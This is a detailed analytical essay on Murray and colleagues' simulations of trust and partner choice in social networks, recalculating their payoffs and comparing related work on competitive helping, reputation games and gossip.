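Murray and colleagues ran their simulation on two real social networks: the friendships among 34 members of a university karate club, which Wayne Zachary studied in the early 1970s, and a group of 333 Facebook users. Every agent starts with a trust level of zero and may choose any level up to 30. Club members may send two invitations per round and Facebook users three, or fewer if they don't have that many friends. An agent with more equally trustworthy friends than invitations picks among them at random. Each partner in a game has two possible moves.

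In the club, trust levels rise slowly at first as agents move just past each other, then in large jumps, and most agents reach 30 and stay there. By the time the jumps begin, an agent loses almost nothing by going well past its nearest rival. At any time, about one member in ten has dropped to zero or close to it. In the Facebook network, about five-sixths of the agents end up at the top level and one-sixth near zero, so the average trust level is about 25.

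The average payoff per round rises from 22.79 when all club members are selfish to 27.58 when they compete, and from 30.91 to 37.75 on Facebook. The competing agents care only about their own payoffs, and none of them plans ahead or punishes anyone.

The limit of 30 is arbitrary, and agents reach it because nothing stops them earlier, but it barely affects how they play. In the seven-agent network, where payoffs averaged 2, a trust level of 2 already achieved about four-fifths of the possible gain. The equivalent trust level here is 4, so agents make most of the climb to 30 only to keep up with rivals.

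### Who drops out

An agent can always stop competing, set its trust level to zero and take what it can from the games it leads. Similarly, firms in the model by Albrecht and Whitmeyer can charge the maximum price and still sell to customers who see no other price. If the firms are alike and a third of the customers who see a firm's price see no other, competition never pushes the firm's margin below a third of the maximum.

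For agents on a network, the value of this fallback is easy to work out. Suppose everyone else is at 30, so in practice they always choose the highest joint payoff. An agent that does the same gets about 7.09 per game on average, whether it leads or follows. If it turns selfish, it can exploit its generous followers and get about 7.94 from each game it leads. That is an extra 0.85 per game, or 1.69 per round for an agent that leads two games. But it loses the invitations it had to compete for, each worth 7.09.

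Being trustworthy is therefore worthwhile if it brings in more than 1.69/7.09, or about 0.24, extra invitations per round, which is about one every four rounds. Such a low threshold makes it less surprising that so many agents stay at the top.

The agents that drop out are mostly those with few friends. Eleven club members have exactly two friends each, and at any given time up to two of these members have low trust levels. Five of the eleven have the same two friends, popular members with 12 and 17 friends of their own. If everyone is at 30, each of the five can expect

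2/12 + 2/17 ≈ 0.28

invitations per round. That is just above the threshold, and puts them only about 0.3 per round ahead of where they would be if they dropped out.

The decision is even closer for member 12, whose only friend has 16 friends and two invitations to send. Member 12 can therefore expect one invitation every eight rounds. Murray and colleagues conclude from their simulation that member 12 does better at zero, where it usually stays. But the calculated payoffs are almost equal, at 7.98 per round for staying at 30 and 7.94 for dropping to zero.

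On these figures, all 34 members staying at 30 looks like an equilibrium, though a fragile one for the members with the fewest opportunities. Some of the dropping out may therefore be due to sampling error, as the researchers also suggest. Their agents estimate payoffs by averaging over 1,000 random games, and that average is typically off by about 0.17, which is more than enough to change member 12's decision. The error doubles when an agent estimates its payoff from leading two games, so it could sometimes mislead the five as well.

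### How a rule for ties can make trust collapse

When most agents are at exactly 30, ties are common, and the outcome depends on how neighbours break them. Murray and colleagues repeated the club simulation with a fixed order of preference, so that the same agents won every tie. Trust levels climbed as before, but once many agents had reached 30, the losers of the ties dropped to zero and the others followed them down. The climb then began again, and this cycle kept repeating.

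A simple example with two agents, Ann and Bob, shows why. They compete for a single invitation from their neighbour, who always chooses Ann if they tie.

1. With both at 30, Ann gets the invitation. Bob can't outbid her, so his trust brings him nothing and he drops to zero.
2. Ann no longer needs to be at 30. She wins ties, so she can drop to zero as well and keep the invitation.
3. Bob now needs only a tiny amount of trust to beat her. He goes to 0.01, Ann matches him, he goes to 0.02, and so on until both are back at 30.

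With random tie-breaking, Bob would get the invitation half the time when both are at 30. Half an invitation per round is worth much more than he loses through his trust, so he stays, and Ann must stay too.

Club members earned an average of 26.54 per round with the fixed order and 27.58 when neighbours broke ties at random. The fixed order also produced cycles and lower payoffs in the other five networks that Murray and colleagues tested, though payoffs there were only 0.6% to 2.5% lower.

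Murray and colleagues then tried to stop the club's cycles by permanently holding five members at 30. They chose members 30 to 34, who come last in the order and would normally start the collapse by dropping out. With those five fixed, many of the others never returned to low trust levels, and the average payoff rose from 26.54 to 26.88.

The improvement is just 1.3%, about a third of what random tie-breaking achieves without any subsidy. The researchers take it as a sign that subsidising a few key agents could raise trust throughout a network. That may be true, but the result comes from a single choice of five agents in one network, and those five include the two popular members with 12 and 17 friends. The average doesn't show whether the five gained or lost by staying at 30, so it doesn't show how large a subsidy they would need.

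Exact ties like these are partly a product of the model, in which agents know each other's trust levels precisely and all reach the same upper limit. When agents estimate trust levels from experience instead, no two estimates are exactly equal, so the order of preference stops mattering. A real employer who always prefers the same candidate among equals could still have a similar effect, because the others may eventually stop trying to impress.

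### Five more networks

The additional tests used alliances among 16 tribes in the highlands of New Guinea, gift exchange among 22 Papuan households, friendships among 70 boys at a small Illinois high school, and friendships among 217 residents of an Australian university hall. The fifth network consisted of 15 women in the American South in the 1930s. The original data recorded which social events each woman attended, so Murray and colleagues linked any two who attended at least three of the same events.

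With random tie-breaking, trust rose steeply and then levelled off in all five networks. Among the tribes and the Papuan households, every agent that reached the highest trust level stayed there. More than 80% of the Southern women had a high trust level at any given time. Removing the links between enemies splits the tribes into two separate groups. Trust in each group rose at its own pace, as expected if agents respond only to rivals within two links.

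### Are the gains too large?

Murray and colleagues report that competition raises average payoffs by 16% to 41% across networks and versions of the model. Most of these increases are larger than is possible in the games.

As in the seven-agent network, each partner in a game has two moves, and all the payoffs come from the same exponential distribution. So selfish partners again average 1.5 times the distribution's mean, or 6 each when the mean is 4.

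Trust can do no better than pick the outcome with the highest joint payoff every time. A game has four possible outcomes, and the joint payoff of each is the sum of two exponential payoffs. Measured in units of the mean payoff, such a sum exceeds *x* with probability

*g*(*x*) = (1 + *x*)e^(−*x*).

The largest of the four exceeds *x* unless all of them fall short, so its average is the integral of 1 − (1 − *g*)⁴ from zero to infinity. Multiplying out the bracket and integrating each term gives

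4 × 2 − 6 × 5/4 + 4 × 26/27 − 103/128 ≈ 3.547.

The partners share this equally on average, so each gets about 1.774 times the mean payoff, or 7.09 when the mean is 4. This is 18.2% more than 1.5 times the mean, which was rounded to 18% earlier.

Trust can't raise the average payoff by more than this unless agents also play more games. The number of games stays the same because no payoff is negative, so agents accept every invitation, however selfish they are.

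For any network, dividing the reported payoff under competition by 1.182 therefore gives the lowest payoff that selfish agents could have earned in the same number of games. These are the results with known trust levels and random tie-breaking:

| Network | Agents | Selfish payoff, reported | Payoff under competition, reported | Reported gain | Lowest possible selfish payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
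| Karate club | 34 | 22.79 | 27.58 | 21.0% | 23.32 |
| Facebook | 333 | 30.91 | 37.75 | 22.1% | 31.93 |
| Highland tribes | 16 | 23.22 | 27.69 | 19.3% | 23.42 |
| Southern women | 15 | 19.34 | 26.84 | 38.8% | 22.70 |
| Papuan households | 22 | 22.75 | 27.39 | 20.4% | 23.17 |
| High school | 70 | 22.94 | 27.33 | 19.2% | 23.11 |
| Residence hall | 217 | 22.29 | 27.35 | 22.7% | 23.13 |

In all seven networks, the reported selfish payoff is lower than it should be. This can be checked directly for the karate club, because the number of games is known. Thirty-three members send two invitations each and member 12 sends one, which makes 67 games per round. Each game involves two members, so the average member plays 134/34 ≈ 3.94 games. Selfish members should therefore earn 3.94 × 6 ≈ 23.65 per round, but the reported figure is 22.79. If all members always chose the highest joint payoff, they would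 earn about 27.96, so the 27.58 reported under competition is plausible for a club in which nearly everyone is at the top.

The problem therefore seems to be in the selfish baselines, and the paper doesn't explain it. The theory is probably not the cause, since it predicted a selfish payoff of 12 in the seven-agent network and the simulation gave 12.01. Agents in these simulations are supposed to know each other's trust levels, so leaders shouldn't be earning less than predicted because they overestimated their followers' trust.

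The Southern women network has the highest reported gains, and an averaging error might explain much of its unusually low baseline, though this is only a guess. The original data covered 18 women, three of whom had too few links to stay in the network. If someone divided the total selfish payoff by 18 instead of 15, the correct average would be 19.34 × 18/15 ≈ 23.2, in line with the other small networks.

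Measured against the calculated baseline of 23.65, competition raises payoffs in the karate club by 16.6% instead of 21.0%. The gain is 12.2% under fixed-order tie-breaking, and holding five members at the top increases it to 13.7%.

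## When competition is too weak or too strong

In the karate club, 22 of the 34 members have more friends than the two invitations they can give each round, so their friends have to compete for them. If members could invite all their friends, being trustworthy would win an agent no extra invitations, and agents would never start bidding. Competition can also be so strong that agents bid away everything they hoped to gain.

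### One centre and five outer agents

Murray and colleagues illustrate weak competition with a star network, in which five outer agents are linked only to a central agent. They can invite no one else, so the central agent gets five invitations per round however it behaves and has no reason to set its trust level above zero.

If the centre can invite four or fewer of the five outer agents, at least one is left out each round, so all five compete by raising their trust levels. If it can invite all five, it does, and their trust levels also drop to zero.

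The games from the earlier simulations (two moves per partner, exponential payoffs with a mean of 4) show what is at stake. Two selfish partners average 6 each. When the selfish centre leads a game with an outer agent at the top trust level, the centre averages 7.94 and the outer agent 4.88. When the outer agent leads, it averages 5.41 and the centre 7.81. Each outer agent leads one game per round and gets an equal share of the centre's *k* invitations, so it earns

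5.41 + 4.88 × *k*/5.

The centre earns 5 × 7.81 + 7.94*k*. These are the average payoffs per round:

| Centre's invitations | Outer agent, all selfish | Outer agent, competing | Centre, all selfish | Centre, others competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 36 | 47.0 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 7.4 | 42 | 55.0 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 8.3 | 48 | 62.9 |
| 4 | 10.8 | 9.3 | 54 | 70.8 |
| 5 | 12.0 | – | 60 | – |

An outer agent that drops out of the competition earns only 6, from the game it leads, so it earns more by competing, even for a single invitation. But all five outer agents would earn more if they could agree to be selfish. With four invitations, competition raises the six agents' total payoff from 108 to about 117, but each outer agent loses about 1.5. The centre gains the whole increase plus what the outer agents lose, much as the snake gained when two shadowbirds wanted its nest.

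The centre's payoff also falls from 70.8 with four invitations to 60 with five, because the fifth ends the competition. For the same reason, a firm that could keep all five of its suppliers busy might prefer to leave one idle each month.

### Two agents with nobody else

With only one outer agent, the star becomes a network of two. Each agent knows that the other must invite it, so neither has to compete. They play two games per round, one led by each, and their average payoffs depend on whether they choose the top trust level or zero:

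| | B trustworthy | B selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **A trustworthy** | 14.2, 14.2 | 10.3, 15.8 |
| **A selfish** | 15.8, 10.3 | 12, 12 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Partner choice can't solve it because there is no other partner to choose, which leaves partner control. Suppose each agent stays trustworthy until the other is selfish and then is selfish forever, a strategy called grim trigger. An agent that turns selfish gains 1.6 once and loses 2.2 in every later round, so turning selfish is a bad idea if the chance of another round is always above about 42%.

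Murray and colleagues' agents can't reason this way because they look only one round ahead. The researchers hope to add strategies like grim trigger, which they think would make the model more realistic for small communities.

### Do real networks avoid the problem?

Murray and colleagues conclude that agents become more trustworthy when invitations are scarce and more selfish when they are abundant. An agent that gets every invitation anyway has no reason to protect its reputation. The researchers find this result counterintuitive, since one might expect people with few opportunities to take all they can from each, and people with many to protect their reputations.

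The result is less surprising if we think of trustworthiness as a way to compete for invitations. Agents have less reason to be trustworthy when there are enough invitations for everyone who wants one. Their incentive depends on the number of rivals per invitation, so adding neighbours who want to be invited strengthens it, while adding invitations weakens it.

Something similar happens among paper wasps, whose subordinate females help a dominant breeder in exchange for membership of her group. In the field experiment reported in *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps*, Grinsted and Field (2017) gave subordinates more places to go by freeing up nesting spots and providing extra nesting partners. The subordinates then helped less, putting less effort into foraging, as the market account predicts. The experiment measured help rather than trustworthiness,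 but it changed the supply of opportunities in real populations.

Murray and colleagues suspect that real social networks avoid the problem. Even if someone has only one friend, that friend usually wants invitations from other people too, and so has to behave well. The researchers conjecture that this is why people are generally trustworthy even when they could take advantage of each other.

The simulations are only a weak test of this conjecture, because agents had so few invitations compared with their number of friends that competition was almost guaranteed. In the university hall, for example, the average resident has 17 friends, and the reported payoffs imply about two invitations each.

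Competition would weaken if agents could send more invitations. If every karate club member could send six, only five members would still have to choose among their friends. These five are popular enough that many others might keep competing for them. But with 17 invitations each, every member could invite everyone they know, and all 34 would do best to be selfish. Whether a real network avoids the problem therefore depends on its members' time and money as well as on who knows whom.

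The conjecture also relies on agents treating all their friends alike. Member 12 of the club has one friend, who has 15 others to impress. If that friend must use a single trust level, member 12 benefits from the competition for the other 15. But if the friend can set a separate level for each neighbour, it can be selfish towards member 12 and still get the invitation. Murray and colleagues think a single level is a simplification, so this assumption is a weak basis for explaining why people don't exploit those who depend on them.

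### Bidding for other people's help

Hammerstein and Noë describe competitive helping as a contest to be the "best Samaritan" on the block, since being a good one may not be enough. Pat Barclay modelled such a contest in 2011. *Runaway Competition* (Wild and Cojocaru, 2016) corrected and extended his analysis.

In the model, each of *N* individuals gives an amount of help *h*, which reduces its own payoff by *h*. Each divides its help among the others in proportion to each recipient's *h*^*z*, where *z* measures how strongly generosity attracts help.

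Suppose Ann gives 2 units, Bob gives 1, and Carla divides her help between them. If *z* is 0, Carla ignores the difference and each gets half. Ann gets two-thirds if *z* is 1, four-fifths if *z* is 2, and 97% if *z* is 5. As *z* rises further, the contest approaches winner-takes-all.

An individual that receives *r* units of help has the payoff

*mr*/(*mx* + *r*) − *h*.

Here *m* is the most that help can be worth, and *x* determines how quickly extra help loses its value. An individual that receives *mx* units gets half the maximum benefit. Cojocaru and Wild (2014) give the example of learning by watching others, where *x* is low if seeing something done once is enough to learn it.

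Barclay concluded that individuals help more in larger markets. To see why, suppose everyone gives the same amount and one individual considers giving slightly more. Each extra unit brings it *z*(*N* − 2)/(*N* − 1) units in return, and each of those is worth *m*²*x*/(*mx* + *h*)². It stops when the return on another unit just covers the cost, at

*h* = *m*(√(*xz*(*N* − 2)/(*N* − 1)) − *x*).

If this is negative, it gives nothing. That happens when *N* is 2, as in the two-agent network, because each individual gets all of the other's help anyway.

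With *m* = 10, *x* = 0.4 and *z* = 1, the formula gives 0.47 for three individuals, 1.96 for ten, 2.26 for fifty and 2.29 for a hundred. The last three match the values Cojocaru and Wild found numerically. Help never exceeds 2.33, however large the market becomes.

Help can grow with every new competitor and still level off. Wild and Cojocaru's statement that helping doesn't increase indefinitely with population size can therefore be true alongside Barclay's claim, although they write that the two seem to conflict. In the example, most of the growth comes from the first ten individuals, and each additional rival makes little difference.

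Their correction matters more for how helping begins. If nobody else helps, an individual loses something by helping and gets nothing back, because the others have nothing to give. At least two individuals must start helping at the same time. By contrast, agent 7 in the seven-agent trust network could start alone, because even a selfish neighbour's invitation was worth having.

Barclay's model can include something similar, called passive help, which individuals provide without giving anything up. Even a small amount gives a lone helper something to gain from attracting partners.

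### When everyone gives too much

Competition can push help past the point where it benefits anyone. For example, in a very large population with *m* = 1, *x* = 0.5 and no passive help, if everyone gives the same amount, everyone's payoff is highest at *h* = √*x* − *x*, or about 0.21. If everyone gives more than that, each individual loses more from the extra help than they gain.

How far competition goes depends on *z* and on who adjusts. Wild and Cojocaru divide the population into two equal halves, each of which changes its help as a block. They find that the two halves can settle at

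*h* = √(*x*(*z* + 1)/2) − *x*.

This is the large-population limit of the formula in their paper, and a direct calculation confirms it. When half the population gives one more unit each, the average help available per head rises by half a unit, so that half's extra generosity stands out from the average only half as much as a single individual's would. Each extra unit therefore brings in (1 + *z*)/2 units in return.

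A single individual in a large population barely affects the average, so an extra unit brings it *z* units. If individuals adjust separately, help settles at √(*xz*) − *x* instead. The two versions give these results:

| *z* | Help, halves adjust | Payoff | Help, individuals adjust | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0 |
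| 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| 5 | 0.72 | −0.13 | 1.08 | −0.40 |

At *z* = 1, competition produces the amount of help that is best for everyone. Individuals give too little when *z* is lower, because generosity attracts too little in return, and too much when *z* is higher. The two halves have lost all their gains to competition by *z* = 3, and separate individuals have lost theirs by *z* = 2. Wild and Cojocaru's formula therefore understates how wasteful competition is when everyone acts alone.

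An individual that gives nothing gets nothing and ends with zero, so anyone with a negative payoff who can quit outright should do so. But the agents in Wild and Cojocaru's simulations change how much they help in very small steps. A small cut reduces the help an agent receives by more than it reduces the help it gives, so the agent can stay stuck in a contest with a negative payoff.

Not all agents get stuck. When *z* is above 1 and the two groups start far enough apart, one group stops competing and the other settles at 0.21, the best common level. In a population of 200 separate agents, more stop competing as *z* rises, while those that continue give more and earn less.

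A little passive help brings the dropouts back and makes competition the only outcome Wild and Cojocaru observe, even when everyone loses by competing. Payoffs become positive only when more passive help is available.

Using a different model of partner choice, Geoffroy, Baumard and André (2019), in *Why cooperation is not running away*, also find that competing to be chosen drives up how much individuals invest in cooperation, until they are no better off than if they had never cooperated. In the model, this waste disappears if individuals can adjust how choosy they are to how cooperative they are, and if they lose almost nothing by changing partners.

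### Why the trust network does better

The network model should be especially prone to this kind of waste, because its invitation rule is as close to winner-takes-all as a contest can get. Yet competition makes karate club members better off on average, by 21% according to Murray and colleagues, or by about 17% compared with the selfish payoff calculated earlier.

The main reason is that agents can bid only sacrifices that raise the joint payoff. Once a pair reaches the outcome with the highest joint payoff, neither partner can offer a further sacrifice, however high its trust level.

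Help in Barclay's model has no such limit. With *x* = 0.5, when everyone already gives 0.5, if everyone gave another unit, each individual would lose 1 and get back only about half that. An individual may still give more, because it can attract help that would otherwise have gone to someone else, but the extra giving is a net loss to the group.

This suggests that it matters whether people compete through conduct their partners value or through displays that mostly serve to outdo rivals. A builder who competes by fixing faults creates value if those faults would have cost the client more than the repair, while one who competes with ever more expensive dinners probably destroys it.

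Limiting agents to useful sacrifices protects the joint payoff, at least on average, but not each agent's share. The outer agents in the star earn 4.88 in games where the selfish centre earns 7.94. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023) identifies the same weakness in agents that care only about the joint payoff, since they may accept a bad deal for themselves as long as the total is high.

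Suppose two partners can have 5 each, or one can have 9 and the other 2. An agent that cares only about the total will accept the 2, even if its partner takes the 9 every time. Wang and Wu show that agents that put the joint payoff first and their own second can prevail. Two such agents can draw lots for the 9 and average 5.5 each. If one of these agents keeps getting 2 from a selfish partner, it can leave and pair with another of its type.

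The outer agents can't do this because they have no links to each other. If they were linked, two of them at the top trust level could play together and average 7.09 each per game. The centre's advantage comes from being their only option, so a few links around the edge of the star would weaken it.

Agents must also be able to recognise others of their own type. Otherwise, an agent that leaves a bad partner may end up with another bad one that only looks better, so leaving may not be worth the risk. Wang and Wu find that when preferences are hidden, agents that put the joint payoff first and their own second can lose out to other types. The type that still prevails values only interactions with its own kind, and tries to maximise the joint payoff in them. It can risk leaving any other partner because it loses nothing it values by doing so.

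## How agents learn whom to trust

So far, every agent has known every other agent's trust level. Real people have to infer it from behaviour, so a reputation can be wrong, and can stay wrong for a while after someone's conduct changes. Murray and colleagues therefore also study agents that estimate each other's trust levels from the games they play.

Trust is only part of what makes a good partner. A skilled hunter who keeps most of the catch may be a worse partner than an average one who shares it. Heintz, Karabegovic and Molnar (2016), in *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance*, describe a study of the Martu, an Aboriginal Australian people, who most often chose generous hunters for joint hunts rather than the most skilled ones. Agents in the network model can use ordinary statistics to estimate what a partner brings to a game, so the trust level is harder to estimate.

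### Reading a partner's choices

Suppose Ann leads a game and has made her move. Bob has four possible replies:

| Reply | Ann gets | Bob gets | Joint payoff | Bob gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| 4 | 13 | 4 | 17 | 6 |

Bob picks the reply with the highest joint payoff that his trust level, δ, allows. If he picks reply 3, he gives up 3, so his δ is at least 3. Reply 4 would have required him to give up 6, so his δ is below 6. Ann estimates δ as the midpoint, 4.5.

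In their next game, Bob can raise the joint payoff by giving up 2, 4 or 5. He gives up 4, which narrows the interval to between 4 and 5. In a third game he can give up 1 or 7, and Ann expects him to give up 1. If he gives up nothing, his trust level must have fallen below 1, and her old interval is out of date. But if it had fallen only to 2, he would still have given up 1, and Ann would not have noticed the drop until a later game in which he could give up, say, 3 and did not.

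Bob can also learn about Ann from her moves as leader, but this is harder because they depend on how she expects him to reply. He remembers what he has shown her, so he can work out her interval for him, its midpoint and the replies she expects. Suppose she expects to get 9 by going up, with a joint payoff of 12, and 7 by going down, with a joint payoff of 14. If she goes down, her δ is at least 2. Bob can infer this only if he knows exactly how Ann forms her estimates, which is a demanding assumption for real people.

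### How long it takes

An agent learns about its neighbours by playing with them, but it can send only a few invitations. Murray and colleagues' agents send some to the neighbours that look best and the rest to others picked at random, in case one of them is better than it looks. This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines with unknown odds. Agents could explore less as they learned more if trust levels never changed, but old knowledge becomes less useful when they do. Agents therefore also track how recently they noticed a change in each neighbour.

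An agent with a bad reputation can lead games itself instead of waiting for another agent to try it as a partner, and its followers will see what it gives up.

Murray and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the average number of games Ann needs to estimate Bob's trust level to within a given margin, as long as his trust level stays the same. She only needs to see him make a sacrifice just below his limit and refuse one just above it. The bound is the average wait for whichever of these happens first, plus the average wait for the other. If each happens in one game in 20, and never both in the same game, the first takes 10 games on average and the other takes 20 more, so the bound is 30. Ann can speed this up by choosing moves that test Bob, but if she ignores her own payoff to do so, he can no longer learn anything about her trust level from her moves.

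When Bob has more options, it can be harder for Ann to learn how much he would give up to raise their joint payoff. In an example from the paper, he has 1,000 replies, and each partner's payoff from each reply is a random number between 0 and 1. His best reply gives him almost 1, but another reply almost certainly gives both of them nearly 1. He can reach the highest joint payoff by giving up about 0.02, so he behaves the same way whether the most he would give up is 0.02 or 0.2. Not knowing which it is doesn't hurt Ann unless Bob later has fewer options and has to give up more to treat her well.

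### Cheating before the news gets out

When an agent becomes selfish, its neighbours take time to notice. Suppose everyone in the karate club is at the top trust level, and one member leads two games per round and joins two. That member earns about 28.4 per round. If it turns selfish while its neighbours still trust it, it earns about 7.94 from each game it leads and, by a similar calculation, about 7.66 from each game it joins, for a total of 31.2 per round. Once its neighbours stop inviting it, it earns only 15.9.

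A selfish follower reveals its selfishness in a little under a quarter of these games, so it might fool each neighbour for four or five games. It gains about 2.8 per round while the deception lasts and loses about 12.5 per round afterwards. An agent that thinks far enough ahead wouldn't do this, but one that thinks only about the next round would, because its next invitations depend on its past behaviour. Some people in experiments also fake generosity until a partner has chosen them. If every agent thought this way, trust would collapse, and Murray and colleagues accept that a short-sighted agent free to change in every round would choose zero.

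They avoid the problem by limiting when agents can change their trust level. In one version, each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of reviewing its level after each round. In the other, all agents review theirs every 100 rounds. At each review, an agent picks the level that would earn it the most once its neighbours have learned what that level is, and keeps it until the next review.

To pick a level, an agent needs to know how trustworthy its rivals seem to the neighbours they share, but it may have no link to those rivals and so be unable to observe them. Murray and colleagues assume that neighbours gossip and share their estimates truthfully. This keeps the model manageable, and they also consider it reasonable for social groups. An agent uses gossip to learn how much trust it has to beat, but still relies on its own experience to choose whom to invite.

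Murray and colleagues call their agents "myopic", but here the agents are short-sighted only about their rivals, not about their own reputations. The researchers concede that the agents are "non-myopic" when they set their trust levels. The agents are unusually patient, because they consider only what they will earn once their reputations have caught up with their behavior and ignore what they could gain by cheating until then. The paper's conclusion that agents become trustworthy without foresight therefore fits the version with known trust levels better.

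Heintz and colleagues' term "calculated Machiavellian strategy" fits these agents more closely. Someone who follows this strategy wants only material benefits but understands that a good reputation can bring them. Heintz and colleagues think people who calculate like this often cheat when they shouldn't, because they undervalue distant benefits or wrongly believe nobody is watching. A habit of behaving well avoids some of these mistakes, and a trust level an agent keeps for 100 rounds works a bit like a habit.

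### Simulations with hidden trust levels

Under these assumptions, hiding trust levels makes little difference to the outcome. Agents in the karate club climb from 0 to 30 in fewer steps than before, and most then move between about 23 and 30. The average payoff per round is 27.54 if everyone reviews at the same time and 27.75 if they review at random times, compared with 27.58 when trust levels are known. Most Facebook users also move between 23 and 30, while a few stay near zero. With reviews every 100 rounds, their average payoff is 38.30, compared with 37.75 when trust levels are known.

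Murray and colleagues attribute the faster climb to agents overestimating their rivals and then going higher than necessary. The way agents form estimates makes this likely. Fewer than one in 140 of these games let an agent raise the joint payoff by giving up more than 10. An agent with a trust level of 10 therefore rarely refuses a useful sacrifice, so its neighbours rarely discover its limit. If the largest sacrifice they have seen it make is 6, and their initial upper bound was 30, they will estimate its trust level at 18, halfway between the two.

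The researchers explain the movement between 23 and 30 as gamesmanship. An agent lowers its trust level when it thinks it has discouraged its rivals, then raises it again when it learns it was wrong. Meanwhile, its rivals notice the drop and try the same thing.

But useful sacrifices of more than 23 come up less than once in 90,000 games, so agents at 23 and 30 behave almost identically, and it's hard to see how the rivals would notice the difference. Errors in the estimates seem a more likely cause. If a neighbour that has never found an agent's upper limit sees the agent give up 16, its estimate jumps to 23, even if the agent's trust level hasn't changed.

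### When doubt makes reputation valuable

In the network model, competition makes agents trustworthy even when everyone knows their trust levels. In an older economic theory, reputation can be worth building because others are unsure what an agent is like.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, start with a puzzle from the economist Reinhard Selten. A chain store has branches in many towns, and in each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival stays out, it gets 0 and the chain gets more than 1. If it enters, the chain can either share the market, which gives the chain 0 and the rival, say, 0.5, or start a price war, which gives the chain −1 and the rival −0.5.

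In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to scare off by fighting, so it will share the market. The rival in the town before that can work this out, so fighting there is pointless too. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so every rival enters and the chain never fights, even though it seems sensible to fight early rivals to scare off later ones.

Kreps and Wilson add a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. This gives even an ordinary chain a reason to fight, because sharing the market once would prove that it is ordinary, and every later rival would enter. Rivals expect a fight, so they stay out. If they think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the chain enjoys price wars, they stay out as long as more than ten towns remain.

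The reputation deters rivals less near the end. If the chance that the chain enjoys fighting is 1 in 10, the rival in the third-last town enters, and an ordinary chain fights it with a probability of only one third. If the chain does fight, the next rival raises its estimate of that chance to 1 in 4.

*Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (Dalkıran and Yüksel, 2016) shows that a firm can build a reputation for honesty in much the same way. In the paper's example, customers buy a firm's expensive product only if they think there is at least a 50% chance that the firm has put in a lot of effort. There is a small chance that the firm is honourable and always makes this effort. Whenever a doubtful customer buys the cheap product and the firm turns out to have made the effort, the next customer thinks the firm is at least twice as likely to be honourable as the previous customer did.

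If that belief starts at 1 in 1,000, nine surprises of this kind raise it above one half. Each surprise costs the firm 1 unit. Once customers trust the firm, it earns 1 unit more from each, so the investment is worthwhile if the firm expects enough customers.

These agents can cheat at any time, but one lapse would reveal that they aren't trustworthy by nature, which gives them a reason not to. The network model doesn't include this reason, because a neighbour that catches an agent cheating starts a new interval, and the agent can win back its reputation. If neighbours suspected that some agents were trustworthy by nature, and were slower to forgive a lapse, agents might stay trustworthy without a rule that holds them to their choices.

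Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* tested a related prediction, that doubt about other players can lead people to cooperate early in a series of games with a fixed end. The theory appeared to predict behaviour well. However, Dalkıran and Yüksel cite a proof by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that an agent can't keep up such a reputation forever if others see only imperfect signs of what it does. In the network model, partners see each other's choices perfectly.

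### Lies, bribes and new names

Agents in the network never lie, although some could gain by it. An agent benefits from trustworthy partners, so it might tell a neighbour that the neighbour's rivals are more trustworthy than they are, as a buyer might invent a cheaper quote. A neighbour that believed this might raise its own trust level or stop competing. Hess and Hagen (2006), in *Psychological Adaptations for Assessing Gossip Veracity*, see a similar difficulty in theories of human cooperation, which rely on truthful gossip even though people compete for good reputations.

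Peters and Fonseca (2020), in *Truth, Lies, and Gossip*, tested how much harm lies do. They had 320 people play 20 rounds of the trust game in groups of 16. After each round, the first player reported the second player's conduct to that player's next partner. About 26% of the messages were false. In half of the groups, two teams of first players competed for a bonus. These players sent false messages to the other team 43% of the time, compared with 20% to their own.

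First players gave less weight to messages from the other team. Even so, second players returned 34% of what they received in the competing groups and 37% in the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the second players didn't know the first players were competing. They might have behaved worse if they had expected others to lie about them. Some lies also supported good conduct, since exaggerating someone's bad behavior reduced that person's later earnings more than the truth did. But other lies made trustworthy players look untrustworthy, which reduced their earnings too.

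In an earlier experiment, reported in *Will Any Gossip Do?*, Fonseca and Peters (2017) found that inaccuracies people introduced themselves did not reduce trust, but high levels of inaccuracy imposed by the researchers did. Gossip may also work partly by reminding people that someone is watching. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment by Fehr and Sutter in which much of gossip's effect came from the mere presence of an observer. The paper adds that gossip can sustain cooperation among language-model agents.

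Agents can also pay others to keep quiet. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) mention an eBay buyer who received a cheque for more than the item had cost after a mix-up, along with a request not to leave a negative comment. A payment like this keeps other buyers from hearing what happened, which breaks the assumption that neighbours share what they know. If a seller instead buys someone else's account, buyers judge the seller by what they learned about the previous owner. In the network model, neighbours would discover the switch only when the new owner made a choice outside the old interval.

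A cheater can also escape a bad reputation by changing names. This can't happen in the network model, where agents keep their identities and links. Friedman and Resnick study players who meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma and can change names for free. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate, and a player who cheats a cooperator earns 2. If everyone trusts newcomers, a player can cheat in every round, change names each time and earn twice as much as an honest player.

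Established players can remove the benefit of taking a new name to escape a bad record by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means cheating them until they have built up a record. This also hurts honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where a few players make mistakes or cause trouble on purpose, no other equilibrium produces much more cooperation.

Newcomers would fare somewhat better in the network model. If neighbours start by assuming that a stranger's trust level could be anywhere from 0 to 30, they estimate it at 15 and prefer the stranger to anyone they have caught behaving selfishly. A cheat could therefore improve its reputation just by changing its name. But neighbours rate an agent above 15 if it has made useful sacrifices and never refused one, so a newcomer surrounded by such agents would still get few invitations at first.

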